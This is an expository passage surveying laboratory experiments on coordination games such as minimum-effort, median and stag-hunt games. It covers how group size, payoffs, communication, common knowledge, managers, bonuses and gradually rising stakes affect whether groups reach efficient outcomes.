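Crawford reports that, under the median rule, each group settled within five or ten rounds on its first-round median, with three minor exceptions. Only 15 percent of players in the main version opened with 7, and all six groups that played it ended below 7. A group could therefore still get stuck at an equilibrium that everyone liked less than another, but its level depended on how the group had started. Under the minimum rule, both groups of nine in Weber's table went to 1.

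In another version, each student played in a group of nine and a group of 27 at the same time. The experimenters found no statistically significant difference between this version and the ordinary one. This is consistent with the arithmetic of threshold games, since extra players do little harm when a few low choices cannot ruin the result.

Devetag and Ortmann object that the minimum and median experiments differ in their payoffs as well as their rule. A player who chose 7 still earned 10 cents if the group's minimum was 1, but lost $1.10 if the median was 1. They suggest that these large possible losses made first choices in the median game more cautious. The secure choice in that game is 3, which never earns less than 50 cents. If so, the median rule's greater tolerance of low choices and its heavier penalties had opposing effects, which a simple comparison of the two games cannot separate.

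A third version of the median game paid players nothing for any round in which they missed the median, even narrowly. In this version, 52 percent of players opened with 7, compared with 15 percent in the main version, so the form of the penalty affected where players started. Yet these groups also settled on their first-round median, so the tendency to stay there did not depend on a penalty that grew with distance. It may still have depended on penalties being severe, as this one was.

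Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin later varied group size and the payoff rule separately. Groups had five or seven players, and payoffs depended on either the second- or the fourth-lowest choice (the second or fourth order statistic). According to Devetag and Ortmann, both changes affected first-round choices, but players reacted more strongly to the order statistic than to group size. The experiment is better evidence that the order statistic matters than that group size doesn't, because going from five players to seven is a small change.

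The rule's effect also depends on which games people have played before. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, gave players a random sequence of games with different order statistics. These players' choices depended less on the statistic than those of players who faced the same one every time. People seem to carry lessons from one coordination game into the next, even when those lessons fit less well.

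### Why the minimum falls quickly and stays down

Suppose first that players choose a whole number from 1 to 7 at random, with every number equally likely. The chance that all n players choose at least k is ((8 − k)/7)^n. Adding these chances for k from 1 to 7 gives the expected minimum:

(1/7)^n + (2/7)^n + … + (7/7)^n

The expected lowest choice is 2.86 for two players, 2.29 for three, 1.57 for six and 1.11 for fifteen, although the average choice is 4 in every case. Real players opened higher than this, but whenever choices are spread out, the lowest choice tends to fall further below the typical one as the group grows.

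Each player then has a reason to choose a lower number. A player who chose 6 and learns that the minimum was 2 has earned 40 cents, but would have earned 80 cents by choosing 2. In a large group, most players are in this position after the first round, even if only one player chose a low number.

But moving towards the minimum does not by itself make the minimum fall. If the lowest player is at 3 and everyone else moves halfway towards 3, the minimum stays at 3 unless someone goes below it. Crawford finds that players above the minimum moved only part of the way towards it on average, yet the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it was not already at 1. Some players must have gone below it, either because they expected others to or for some other reason.

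He compares the process to a series of faculty meetings that cannot start until everyone has arrived. Everyone wants to start on time, but nobody likes to wait. Arrival times vary at first, so the punctual members waste time waiting and come a little later to the next meeting. Some misjudge this and come later than the last person did before. The starting time slips until people can predict one another, and by then they are all used to arriving late. The problem is milder with a small faculty or a quorum of half the members.

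Crawford turned this account into a mathematical model in 1995, and his 1997 paper gives a simplified version in which effort can take any value and not just whole numbers. Each player starts at a common level plus or minus a personal deviation. After that:

new effort = (1 − β) × own last effort + β × last minimum + new personal deviation

The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how far players move towards the minimum they have just heard. The deviations are random, average zero, and differ from player to player. They represent strategic uncertainty and shrink as players learn what to expect from each other.

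With these rules, the expected fall can be calculated for each round. The minimum lies below the average choice by an amount that depends on the spread of choices and the number of players, and a share β of that gap carries over into everyone's next choice. The deviations average zero, but the lowest one sets the minimum, so their effect on the group is downward.

Suppose players' starting choices follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that β is one half, and that each round's new deviations have a standard deviation of 1.5 divided by the round number. The table gives the expected results from Crawford's formula, ignoring that real players had to choose whole numbers between 1 and 7. In the last column, players adjust towards the median instead of the minimum.

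| Round | Minimum, 3 players | Minimum, 15 players | Median, 15 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The players in all three columns behave the same way. The large group falls faster only because the lowest of 15 deviations is usually further below the average than the lowest of three. Under the median rule, high and low deviations cancel on average, so there is no steady drift, although a particular group's median can still move up or down by chance.

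The model also accounts for the behavior of paired players who changed partners every round. A unit of effort returns twice its cost if the partner matches it, so it is worth adding when more than half of the possible partners are at the new level or above. A player's best choice is therefore the median effort of the whole pool. The model predicts no general fall in effort, and Crawford reports none. It does not cover fixed pairs, because it assumes players ignore how their choices might influence what others do later.

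Whether a group stays at the level it reaches depends on how fast the deviations shrink. Crawford proved that if they shrink fast enough for the sum of their variances over all rounds to be finite, the players' choices converge with certainty to a common level, which is an equilibrium. He calls this lock-in. When he and Bruno Broseta estimated the model from the experimental data, they found that the deviations started large and declined gradually, but in all but one case fast enough to produce lock-in. Groups simulated with these estimates ended up at much the same range of levels as the real ones.

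This differs from stochastic stability, in which players never stop making small mistakes and the starting point eventually stops mattering. Crawford shows that if all mistakes are equally likely, the method predicts the lowest effort whenever payoffs depend on an order statistic below the median, regardless of the number of players. That prediction is right for 15 players under the minimum rule, but it is the same for three players, and groups of three were spread over nearly the whole range of efforts in the fifth round. A model with lock-in predicts such variety, because an accident in an early round can have a permanent effect.

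Once a large group is at 1, a single member can do almost nothing to change it. A player who moves alone from 1 to 7 earns 10 cents instead of 70. The minimum stays at 1, and because the experimenters normally announced only the minimum, the others don't learn that anyone tried. Even if they did, it would make sense for each of them to join only if they expected all the others to do the same.

Two players who choose 1 are enough to block a group of any size in this way. If either moves up, the other keeps the minimum at 1, so neither can tell that the rest of the group has chosen higher numbers. In a pair whose members have chosen different numbers, only the lower player is at the minimum. That player hears a minimum equal to his or her own choice, knows that the partner chose at least as much, and can try a higher number next time. If the minimum rises, the player gains from the attempt.

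Weber notes that groups whose minimum effort had fallen to the lowest level could not raise it afterwards. He found that large groups could reach high effort if they started as pairs and added members who knew the group's history, but this avoids the collapse rather than reversing it.

### Rival explanations

The rounds with free effort are good evidence that the students understood the game, so strategic uncertainty is a more likely reason for these results than confusion. Most players moved to 7 as soon as it became safe and went back down when it became risky again, which is hard to do by accident. They also fell faster the second time, with a larger share reaching 1 in five rounds than had in the original ten. Confusion should have made them slower or more erratic.

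Confusion may still have played a part. Devetag and Ortmann point out that a payoff table with seven choices is harder to read than one with two, and that experimenters have done little to test how players understand such tables. When payoffs depend on the lowest choice in the group, one confused person in 15 is enough to start the others lowering their choices.

Risk aversion is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't seem to account for the difference between large groups and pairs. The calculations so far have assumed that players care only about their average earnings. A player who dislikes risk would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the others will choose 7 before choosing it over 1. But people's attitudes to risk don't change when they move from a large group to a pair, and in Texas many of the same students who had ended up choosing 1 in a large group moved to 7 with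 a fixed partner.

Larger groups are more likely to contain someone exceptionally cautious, but the results in the group-size table get worse with size much faster than this alone would explain. As a rough test, if each person independently had the same chance of being so cautious that the group could not reach 7, the 86 percent success rate in pairs would imply a chance of about 7 percent per person. Then 80 percent of groups of three, 64 percent of groups of six and 32 percent of groups of 15 should have reached 7. The actual figures were 18 percent, zero and zero. Cautious individuals may well have started the fall in some groups.

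Attitudes to risk could also explain why low results last. Al-Ubaydli, writing about a stag hunt with many players, points out that a risk-averse group may keep producing the same poor outcome because its members prefer the safer action each time, and an observer could mistake this for the effect of precedent. A fresh start would help a group held back by its history, but not one whose members remain just as cautious. The free-effort rounds in Texas gave players something close to a fresh start and did not help for long, which by itself fits either explanation. Devetag and Ortmann found in 2006 that experimenters had hardly studied directly how risk attitudes affect these games.

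Coarse feedback might contribute to coordination failure, because players who are told only the group's lowest choice can't see any of the higher ones. In some of the 1990 sessions, the experimenters announced everyone's choices, and Crawford judges from the results that doing so in all of them would have made little difference. Devetag and Ortmann's survey describes two later experiments in which information about all the choices improved coordination and one, by Devetag, in which it did not. The benefit seems to be greater in smaller groups. Learning that 13 others chose 7 is encouraging, but the group's minimum is still 1 if one player chose 1.

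Ten rounds may also be too few for players to work up to higher choices. Berninghaus and Ehrhart gave groups more rounds and reduced the payoff per round to match, so trying a higher number in any one round cost less. The groups did better, but they did not fully reach the best equilibrium, and first-round choices were no higher. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin, in the experiment with groups of five and seven, used 101 effort levels and twice the usual number of rounds. Their players tended to raise their choices in small steps. Payoffs there depended on the second- or fourth-lowest choice, so one person who lagged behind could not cancel everyone else's progress, as one could in a weakest-link game.

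People choose higher effort when it costs them less. In the large groups, effort fell to 1 when each unit cost 10 cents, but almost every player chose 7 when effort was free. Goeree and Holt also found more high effort at lower costs in groups of two and three. The potential-function condition predicts that groups of 15 will switch between low and high effort at a cost of about one and a third cents per unit. The 1990 experiment tested only costs of 10 cents and zero, so it supports the predicted direction but not the specific threshold.

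The penalty for wasted effort is also less of a rival explanation than the others. Without a penalty, it doesn't matter what anyone else will do, so strategic uncertainty has no effect. Coordination collapses only if people lose something by being wrong about the others and the group is large enough that they are likely to be wrong.

### How common coordination failure is

In a 2003 book on experimental game theory, Colin Camerer listed "coordination failure is common" as one of the field's basic conclusions. Devetag and Ortmann dispute this in their survey, concluding that failure is probably the exception, both in laboratories and outside them.

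They acknowledge that several teams reproduced the original result with the same or similar payoffs. But they stress that most of these repetitions were the starting point for experiments that changed the conditions, and that many of the changes helped. Groups did better when the safe choice was less attractive, when effort was cheaper, when they had more rounds or smaller steps, when they stayed with the same partners, or when they could exchange messages before playing.

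Coordination can fail even between two players. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran a stag hunt in which players earned 800 points for the safe action, 1,000 each if both took the risk, and nothing for taking it alone. Players met a series of different partners and could not communicate, and they very frequently failed to coordinate.

Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio also used a two-player stag hunt without communication, but they changed the safe payoff at random in each of 75 rounds and shuffled the action labels so that players could not simply repeat earlier choices. They told each player that their partners would always come from the same seven people. In the last ten rounds, players chose the risky action about 90 percent of the time, even when the safe action was risk-dominant. Devetag and Ortmann think that the changing payoffs made players look for a general principle, and that expecting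 to meet the same few people again helped build trust.

This is strong evidence that two people can often reach the better outcome in a stag hunt, and that one particular experimental design had made failure look more inevitable than it is. It is weaker evidence about large groups under the minimum rule, because many of the successes on Devetag and Ortmann's list come from pairs, small groups, or games in which one low choice doesn't decide the result. Weber adds that large groups struggle with the minimum-effort game even when their members can communicate. Camerer's description is right for unaided groups of six or more with the usual payoffs, and may even understate the difficulty.

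Devetag and Ortmann argue that features such as communication, observation and repeated dealings make experiments more realistic and also help groups coordinate. This is plausible, but they concede that a survey of laboratory studies can hardly settle how widespread coordination failure is outside the laboratory. Researchers would first need to agree on which features matter and measure how often they occur in real groups. When Devetag and Ortmann wrote, almost nobody had tried to match the payoffs in these experiments to those of an actual workplace.

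Weber begins by observing that large firms and communities often coordinate well, although large groups in the laboratory almost never do. Survivorship bias may explain part of this difference. Firms whose members could not rely on one another may have closed or stayed small, so the large firms that remain are not a fair sample of all groups that tried to grow.

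## Human remedies that change what members expect of each other

Large firms may also coordinate better than laboratory groups because their members can talk, listen to a manager and watch each other work. These measures can help only by making each player more confident that the others will take the risk, because they don't change the payoffs or the membership. Experimenters have tested them both on new groups, to prevent failure, and on groups already stuck at low effort.

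### Messages between two players

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Blume and Ortmann (2007) point out in *The effects of costless pre-play communication* that players can ignore what they hear, so cheap talk doesn't remove any of a game's equilibria.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, added messages to their two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 800 and 1,000 points. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, gives their results for the last 11 of 22 rounds. No pair reached the better outcome without messages, but 53 percent did when one player could announce an intended action, and 90 percent did when both could.

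With a one-way message, the receiver learns something about the sender, but the sender learns nothing in return and has to hope the receiver believed it. If both players announce the risky action, both get some reassurance. But a second message can do harm when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. One message should settle what they do, but two simultaneous messages may contradict each other.

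### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that an agreement to take the risk may give each player no information about what the other will do. In his example, two players earn 9 each if both take the risk, and a player who takes it alone earns 0. A player who plays safe earns 7 if the other is also safe, and 8 if the other takes the risk. A player who intends to play safe therefore gains 1 by persuading the other to take the risk. Since honest and dishonest players would both announce the risky action, the announcement shouldn't change anyone's mind.

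The objection doesn't apply to the game that Cooper and DeJong's team used, because the safe action there pays 800 whatever the other player does. It applies in part to the minimum-effort game. Under the 1990 payoffs, a player who plans to choose 4 earns 40 cents if someone else chooses 1 and a dollar if everyone else chooses 7, so that player has a reason to announce 7. A player who plans to choose 1 earns 70 cents in any case and gains nothing by lying.

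Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought the argument was strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. A sender who expects the other player to believe the message does best by keeping to it, since taking the risk together yields 9 and playing safe against a trusting partner yields 8. Farrell had also suggested that it might matter whether the sender chooses an action before or after sending the message. A sender who has already chosen the safe action can only gain by announcing the risky one, but sending the message may still influence a sender who has yet to choose.

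Charness tested both ideas on students in Barcelona, who had a new partner each round and sent one-way messages on slips of paper. The table shows how often senders announced the risky or cooperative action, and how often both players then took it.

| Game and order of events | Senders who announced it | Pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 95% | 86% |
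| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 79% | 2% |

The stag hunts all had the feature Aumann objected to. When the message came first, it worked about equally well in three versions, in which a player had to be between 67 and 88 percent confident in the other to justify the risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, these students were quite willing to break a written promise when doing so paid. They kept their word in the stag hunt because they expected the other player to believe it.

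When the sender had to choose before sending the message, two of six groups took the risk nearly every time, two soon played safe nearly every time, and the other two stayed mixed. Devetag and Ortmann's survey lists Charness's experiment as evidence for Aumann, which fits these groups but not those in which the message came first.

Aumann's argument found more support in an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, in which both players sent messages. Players announced the risky action 81 percent of the time but took it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Even when both had announced it, they took it only half the time. When Charness used the same payoffs with one-way written messages, 84 percent of pairs reached the better outcome. The difference might come from the use of paper slips, the different students or the difficulty of interpreting two messages at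 once. Messages made people more willing to take the risk in both experiments, so the messages carried some information, but how much people trusted them depended on details that the theory leaves out.

### Messages in groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann used the 1990 payoff rule with groups of nine. In eight groups, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each of eight rounds, and a screen showed how many players had sent each number. Four other groups played without messages. By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the groups with messages and in none of the groups without.

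Earnings also improved, and they are a better test than the majority's choices because one low choice is enough to spoil the result in this game. A player could earn at most $10.40 over the eight rounds. Average earnings were between $4.23 and $4.90 in the groups without messages, and above $7 in six of the eight groups with them. Only one group had every player choose 7 in every round. Players in one of the groups with messages averaged $3.90, less than in any group that could not communicate.

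About 80 percent of players chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. In three of the four groups without messages, one player opened with 1, and the others soon lowered their choices. Players with messages could keep announcing 7 after a bad round, and in most of these groups enough of them kept choosing high numbers or returned to them. Blume and Ortmann suggest that players were using the messages to negotiate, which would explain why the full benefit took several rounds to appear.

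Most players did what they said they would. In the first round, 86 percent of those who announced 7 chose it. In the two groups that failed, many players announced 7 and then chose less, as Aumann's argument would suggest, while others announced 1 and chose it. Blume and Ortmann think the players who announced 1 may not have wanted to mislead people when they had nothing to gain from it.

Messages also helped under the more forgiving median rule. Most players ended up choosing 7 in seven of the eight groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without. In this game, messages also raised the share of players who chose 7 in the first round, from 29 to 54 percent. Fewer players started high without messages in this game, so there was more room for improvement.

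### Common knowledge

Suppose a manager wants 15 colleagues to choose high effort and emails each of them separately. Each colleague knows about the request but not whether anyone else received it. Even if the email says that everyone received it, a colleague may still wonder whether the others have read it, or whether they believe everyone else has. If the manager makes the request at a meeting, everybody hears it, sees the others hearing it, and knows that the others can see this. The request is then common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

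This matters because high effort in a weakest-link game is worthwhile only if all the other players choose it too. If each colleague independently has a 95 percent chance of reading the email, and will choose high effort only after reading it, then by the earlier calculation high effort is not quite worth the risk in a group of 15. At a meeting, they all hear the request together. Some may still disregard it, but nobody has to worry that a colleague missed it.

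In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested the effect of reading a message aloud. Players in groups of five each chose one of seven effort levels from 1.1 to 1.7. As in the 1990 experiment, raising one's effort cost half as much as an equal rise in the group's lowest effort paid. In the first five rounds, which they played without help, the lowest effort averaged about 1.3, and groups reached the best equilibrium in only 1 percent of plays. The experimenters then handed out a sheet advising everyone to pick 1.7 in every round and explaining that all would earn the most if everyone did so.

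All players knew that the others had the same sheet. Groups that received only the sheet reached the best equilibrium in 56 percent of the remaining plays. When an experimenter also read the message aloud, groups reached it in 88 percent, and their minimum never fell below 1.6. Reading aloud may have removed doubt about whether everyone had read the sheet. It may also have made the advice sound more like an instruction, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

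These results are from groups whose members stayed together. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, neither form of the message solved the problem, but a bonus did. A common message may therefore work only if players can also see that others follow it, which players who stay together can check after one round with the same partners.

Advice can also come from earlier players. In a related study, *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra distinguish private advice, which only one successor sees, from public advice, which goes to the whole next generation. They call public advice common knowledge when someone also reads it aloud. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher used this approach with the 1990 minimum-effort game in a 2009 study. Groups of eight played ten rounds, and each member then wrote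 advice for a successor. Members received their own earnings plus an amount equal to their successors', so they had good reason to give useful advice.

According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, this advice led groups to the best equilibrium only when everyone received all of it and heard it read aloud. Each generation consisted of new players, so the advice prevented failure in a new group rather than rescuing one that had failed. Better advice also made success more likely. Reading poor advice aloud could presumably make everyone equally sure that the others would be cautious.

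A recommendation seems to need less publicity to work in pairs than in groups of eight. Bangun, Chaudhuri, Prak and Zhou recommended the risky action to pairs in a stag hunt, and more than 90 percent of the pairs reached the better outcome. According to Devetag and Ortmann, the recommendation worked whether it was common knowledge or only "almost" common knowledge. They suspect that the results differed from those for the groups of eight because the task was simpler. Group size may also contribute, since a player in a pair has to worry about only one other person's understanding.

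### Leaders and managers

In *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001), small and large groups played a coordination game for two or three rounds, then a randomly chosen player gave a speech urging everyone to choose the efficient action. Small groups did well and large groups did badly, much as in earlier experiments without speeches. The players still credited the leaders of the small groups and blamed those of the large ones. In a second experiment, both small and large groups coordinated well, but the players gave the second leader less credit than the first.

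A speech to the whole group makes the request public, but each listener still has to judge whether the others will act on it. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov had players in a minimum-effort game state in advance how they would respond to a leader. They concluded that coordination kept failing because some players did not follow the leader.

Managers had more success in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005), which studied how to rescue groups that had already failed. Four workers each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week, and the lowest choice determined the firm's output. Each hour cost a worker 5 points. For the first ten rounds, each hour of the group's minimum earned every worker a bonus of only 6 points, and nobody could communicate. By the tenth round, 77 of 86 firms had a minimum of zero.

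In most firms, another player then took over as manager for the remaining 20 rounds and chose a bonus between 6 and 15 points each round. Some managers could also write to all the workers, and some could receive replies as well. The workers could never write to each other. The table shows the average minimum effort, in hours, after the managers took over.

| What the manager could do | Firms | All firms | Cleveland | Barcelona |
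|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the bonus | 28 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Set the bonus and write to workers | 27 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| Set the bonus, write to workers and read replies | 21 | 20.1 | 28.0 | 16.9 |

Average bonuses were 9 to 10 points in all three cases, so the improvement came mainly from communication. The combined figures understate the value of replies, because most firms with one-way messages were in Cleveland, where firms did better, and most firms with replies were in Barcelona. Within each city, replies added about 12 hours. One-way messages hardly helped in Barcelona.

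The most effective managers asked for a particular effort, explained that everyone would gain, and drew attention to how well the workers were being paid. Workers helped most by advising the manager on how to approach the other workers. One worker, whose manager was changing the bonus without ever writing, wrote, "Send us some messages....."

Brandts and Cooper also estimated how talk and pay affected a manager's profit in the same round. Asking for effort raised profit by about 33 percent, and pointing out the benefits raised it by about 19 percent. Raising the bonus by one point slightly reduced profit on average, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. Even when the previous minimum had been zero, a higher bonus raised profit by only about 6 percent.

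This comparison is less reliable than the one between firms with and without messages. Managers chose what to say, so those who wrote good messages may have been better managers in other ways, although the estimates adjust for the firm's effort in the previous two rounds. Profit was also calculated after subtracting pay, with no charge for messages. And the messages worked partly by pointing out that there was money to be made. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pay is unimportant, and bonuses have rescued groups in other experiments.

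Talking did not get every firm out of low effort. Even with replies, average effort was only about half the maximum, and across the whole experiment 22 firms stayed at zero throughout the last 20 rounds.

Managers may also lose influence if they urge action too often. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied leaders who knew more than their followers about the returns on a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it. To protect their credibility, the leaders sometimes did not recommend a potentially profitable investment. This restraint is a practical answer to Aumann's problem, since followers learn more from a recommendation if the leader doesn't always make it.

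### Watching others choose

Players have less need to rely on promises when they can see each other's choices before those choices become final. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) gave groups of six players 60 seconds in each round to raise or lower their efforts. Everyone started at an effort of 1, and only the choice showing at the end counted. Some players saw the choices of all five others live, some saw only those of their two neighbours in a ring, and some saw none. After each round, all players learned everyone's final choice.

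Eight of ten groups reached the best equilibrium when players had a full view, compared with four of ten when players saw only their neighbours and five of ten when they had no live view. Five of ten is high for groups of six, probably because effort cost somewhat less relative to its benefit than in 1990 and players could see all the final choices.

Seeing two neighbours reduced wasted effort. In the first round, the group's total effort above its minimum was 15.9 with no live view, 10.4 with this partial view and 5.1 with a full view. But the partial view did not significantly raise the minimum. Deck and Nikiforakis think this is because members can't tell whether a neighbour's high choice means that the people further round the ring are also choosing high effort, or that the neighbour is trying to persuade someone who isn't.

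In one group with a partial view, everyone had reached an effort of 7 with three seconds left in the fourth round. One player then lowered their effort. Their two neighbours reacted, the next neighbours followed, and by the end of the round four players had dropped from 7 to 1. Late drops in effort also happened under a full view at first, but they largely disappeared in the second half of the experiment. Under a partial view, they continued in eight of ten groups.

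Choices made before the last second only signaled what players intended, because players could still reverse them. Letting players raise their effort but not lower it would prevent such panics. Robert Dorsey tried a similar rule in a public goods game and found that watching contributions live significantly raised them only when players could not take them back and the project needed a minimum total.

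### Group size

The table shows how many people had to coordinate in each experiment and when the measure began.

| Measure | People who had to coordinate | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements by one or both players (Cooper and colleagues, Charness) | 2 | Before the first round |
| Announcements by everyone (Blume and Ortmann) | 9 | Before the first round |
| Advice from earlier players (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher) | 8 | Before the first round |
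| Advice read aloud (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit) | 5 | After five poor rounds |
| Managers' messages (Brandts and Cooper) | 4 | After ten rounds, mostly ending at zero |
| Live view of choices (Deck and Nikiforakis) | 6 | In the first round |
| A leader's speech (Weber and colleagues) | Small and large groups | After two or three rounds |

Only the speech was tried on groups of more than nine people, and the measures that clearly rescued struggling groups did so with four or five. Brandts and Cooper deliberately used only four workers because they expected a very large group to be so hard to turn round that "we would learn nothing from the exercise". Weber and colleagues compared group sizes directly, and in their first experiment size mattered much more than the speech.

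Devetag and Ortmann treat cheap talk as a substitute for a smaller group. That is reasonable for groups of nine but may not hold for much larger ones. Suppose everyone announces 7 and each player has an 86 percent chance of choosing it, as in the first round of Blume and Ortmann's experiment. Under the 1990 payoffs, this is reliable enough to justify choosing 7 in groups of up to five. In a group of five, the chance that all four others keep their word is 55 percent. It falls to about 30 percent in a group of nine and to less than one in a million in a group of 100. Six of the groups of nine did well anyway, which suggests that their members became more reliable with practice.

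A full live view has a similar weakness. Deck and Nikiforakis attribute each of the two failures under a full view to one player who kept lowering their effort near the end of the round. If 2 in every 60 people behaved this way, about 18 percent of groups of six would contain at least one such player, compared with 64 percent of groups of 30 and 97 percent of groups of 100. A full view would not help those groups reach the best equilibrium unless the others could also persuade those players to keep their effort up.

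Reading a message aloud can remove doubt about whether everyone in a group of any size received it, because 100 people can hear it as easily as five. But each extra member still adds doubt about whether everyone will act on it.

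## Human remedies that change payoffs or membership

A manager who can't make workers trust one another more can try to arrange the work so that they need less trust. A larger reward for joint effort makes the risk worth taking at a lower chance of success, and a player who depends on fewer people has fewer to worry about. Growing the group slowly and raising the stakes slowly leave the required confidence about the same, but let the group build a record that justifies it.

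### Higher bonuses

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) used the same kind of four-worker firm as their experiment with managers, where messages achieved more than pay, but the experimenters set the bonus and nobody could communicate. An hour of effort again cost a worker 5 points, and each hour of the group's minimum effort earned every worker a bonus of B points. In a firm stuck at zero, a worker therefore gains on average by raising effort if the chance that all three colleagues do the same is above 5/B.

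| Bonus per hour | Chance needed that all three colleagues follow | Confidence needed in each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Brandts and Cooper give the last figure as 76 percent, but their payoffs imply 71 percent, because ten hours of effort loses 50 points if the others don't follow and gains 90 if they do.

After ten rounds with a bonus of 6, 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum of zero. In 43 of them, at least two workers were choosing zero, so no worker could have raised the minimum alone. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 38 of the firms stuck at zero. Ten rounds later, all four workers were giving the full 40 hours in 15 of these firms, 11 still had a minimum of zero, and the other 12 had a minimum in between.

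Larger increases did no better than small ones. All four workers reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 stuck firms whose bonus rose to 14, compared with 8 of the 14 firms whose bonus rose to 8 or 10. With so few firms, the difference could be due to chance, though Brandts and Cooper doubt it. They speculate that workers who were already earning well with a bonus of 14 had less reason to look for something better. In the version they published in 2006, they still concluded that large increases work no better.

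A bonus of 14 did not rescue more firms than a bonus of 8, as it should have if bonuses worked only by lowering the confidence that workers need. Brandts and Cooper conclude that a bonus increase works mainly as a signal. All four workers see it at the same moment, and each can guess that the others will take it as a reason to try again. But announcing a bonus without raising it had no lasting effect. In ten firms, the experimenters paused after round 10 and announced the same bonus of 6 again. Average effort rose from 9 hours to 16 in the next round but was back where it started by round 15, and minimum effort never rose. In the firms that received an increase, average effort rose from 8 hours to 24.

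One determined worker was rarely enough for a firm to recover. The firms that recovered tended to have several workers who immediately raised their effort by at least 20 hours, although this link just missed statistical significance.

A temporary bonus increase can have a lasting effect. The experimenters cut the bonus from 14 to 10 in some firms, and average minimum effort kept rising. In ten others they cut it back to 6. Eight of these firms had a minimum effort above zero before the cut, and four of the eight kept or regained their level. The outcome depended on how workers reacted when a colleague reduced effort. In the two firms that recovered from a drop, the other workers kept their effort up until the colleague returned to the earlier level. In the four that didn't recover, at least one other worker also reduced effort.

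Workers in this experiment could see all four efforts after each round. Brandts and Cooper report far fewer recoveries in a related experiment where workers were told only the minimum effort. Waiting another ten rounds before raising the bonus also made the increase slightly less effective, because workers who tried a higher effort gave up sooner.

Brandts and Cooper's main example from outside the laboratory is Continental Airlines in the 1990s. One late flight ties up gates, crews and aircraft that other flights need, so one slow team can spoil the work of many. Marc Knez and Duncan Simester studied the airline's bonus for on-time arrival, which covered all its employees, and argued that covering everyone mattered because it assured each team that the others would also try harder.

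### Prizes and fines

Competition between groups can raise the reward for joint effort in the same way. Suppose the 1990 payoff rule also gave 60 cents to each member of the group with the higher minimum, and a minimum of 7 were sure to win. A player choosing between 7 and 1 should then choose 7 if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one third. Without the bonus, that chance must be at least one half. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports that Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel found in 2002 that groups coordinated better when they had to outperform each other.

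A fine makes the safe choice less attractive. If anyone who chooses 1 loses 30 cents, the chance that everyone else will choose 7 needs to be only one quarter, instead of one half, for 7 to be worth choosing. In a group of 15, the confidence a player needs in each of the others then falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, so a small fine does little for a large group. A fine of more than 60 cents would make 7 better than 1 whatever the others did. But somebody has to impose the fine, and if members must do so at their own expense, they may all have little reason to start once everyone has settled on 1.

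### Raising the stakes in steps

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether groups can work up to a risky project through smaller ones. Students in Beijing played in fixed groups of four, without communicating. In each round, a player could give a set stake or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. Otherwise, those who gave lost it.

A player should therefore give if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all three others will, which requires a confidence of 0.79 in each of them. This threshold is the same whether the stake is 2 points or 14. Yet more than 90 percent of players gave in the first round when the stake was 2, compared with 60 percent when it was 14. If four players give independently at these rates, all four give about 66 percent of the time at the low stake and 13 percent at the high one.

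The experimenters compared three schedules, with 18 groups on each. All groups faced the same high stake, usually 14, in rounds 7 through 12.

| Stakes in the first six rounds | Groups in which all four gave in round 7 | In round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 throughout, then a jump | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

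About 70 percent of the groups on both low-starting schedules succeeded in the early rounds, but practice at a low stake was not enough to sustain that success when the stake jumped from 2 to 14. The share of players who gave fell by 15 percentage points, and the share of successful groups fell by about 40, because a group fails if even one member withdraws. Ye and colleagues argue that players who succeed at a stake of 10 have good evidence about what the others will do at 12, whereas players who succeed at 2 learn little about what the others will do at 14. The difference between the gradual schedule and the jump is only borderline significant over the six high-stake rounds.

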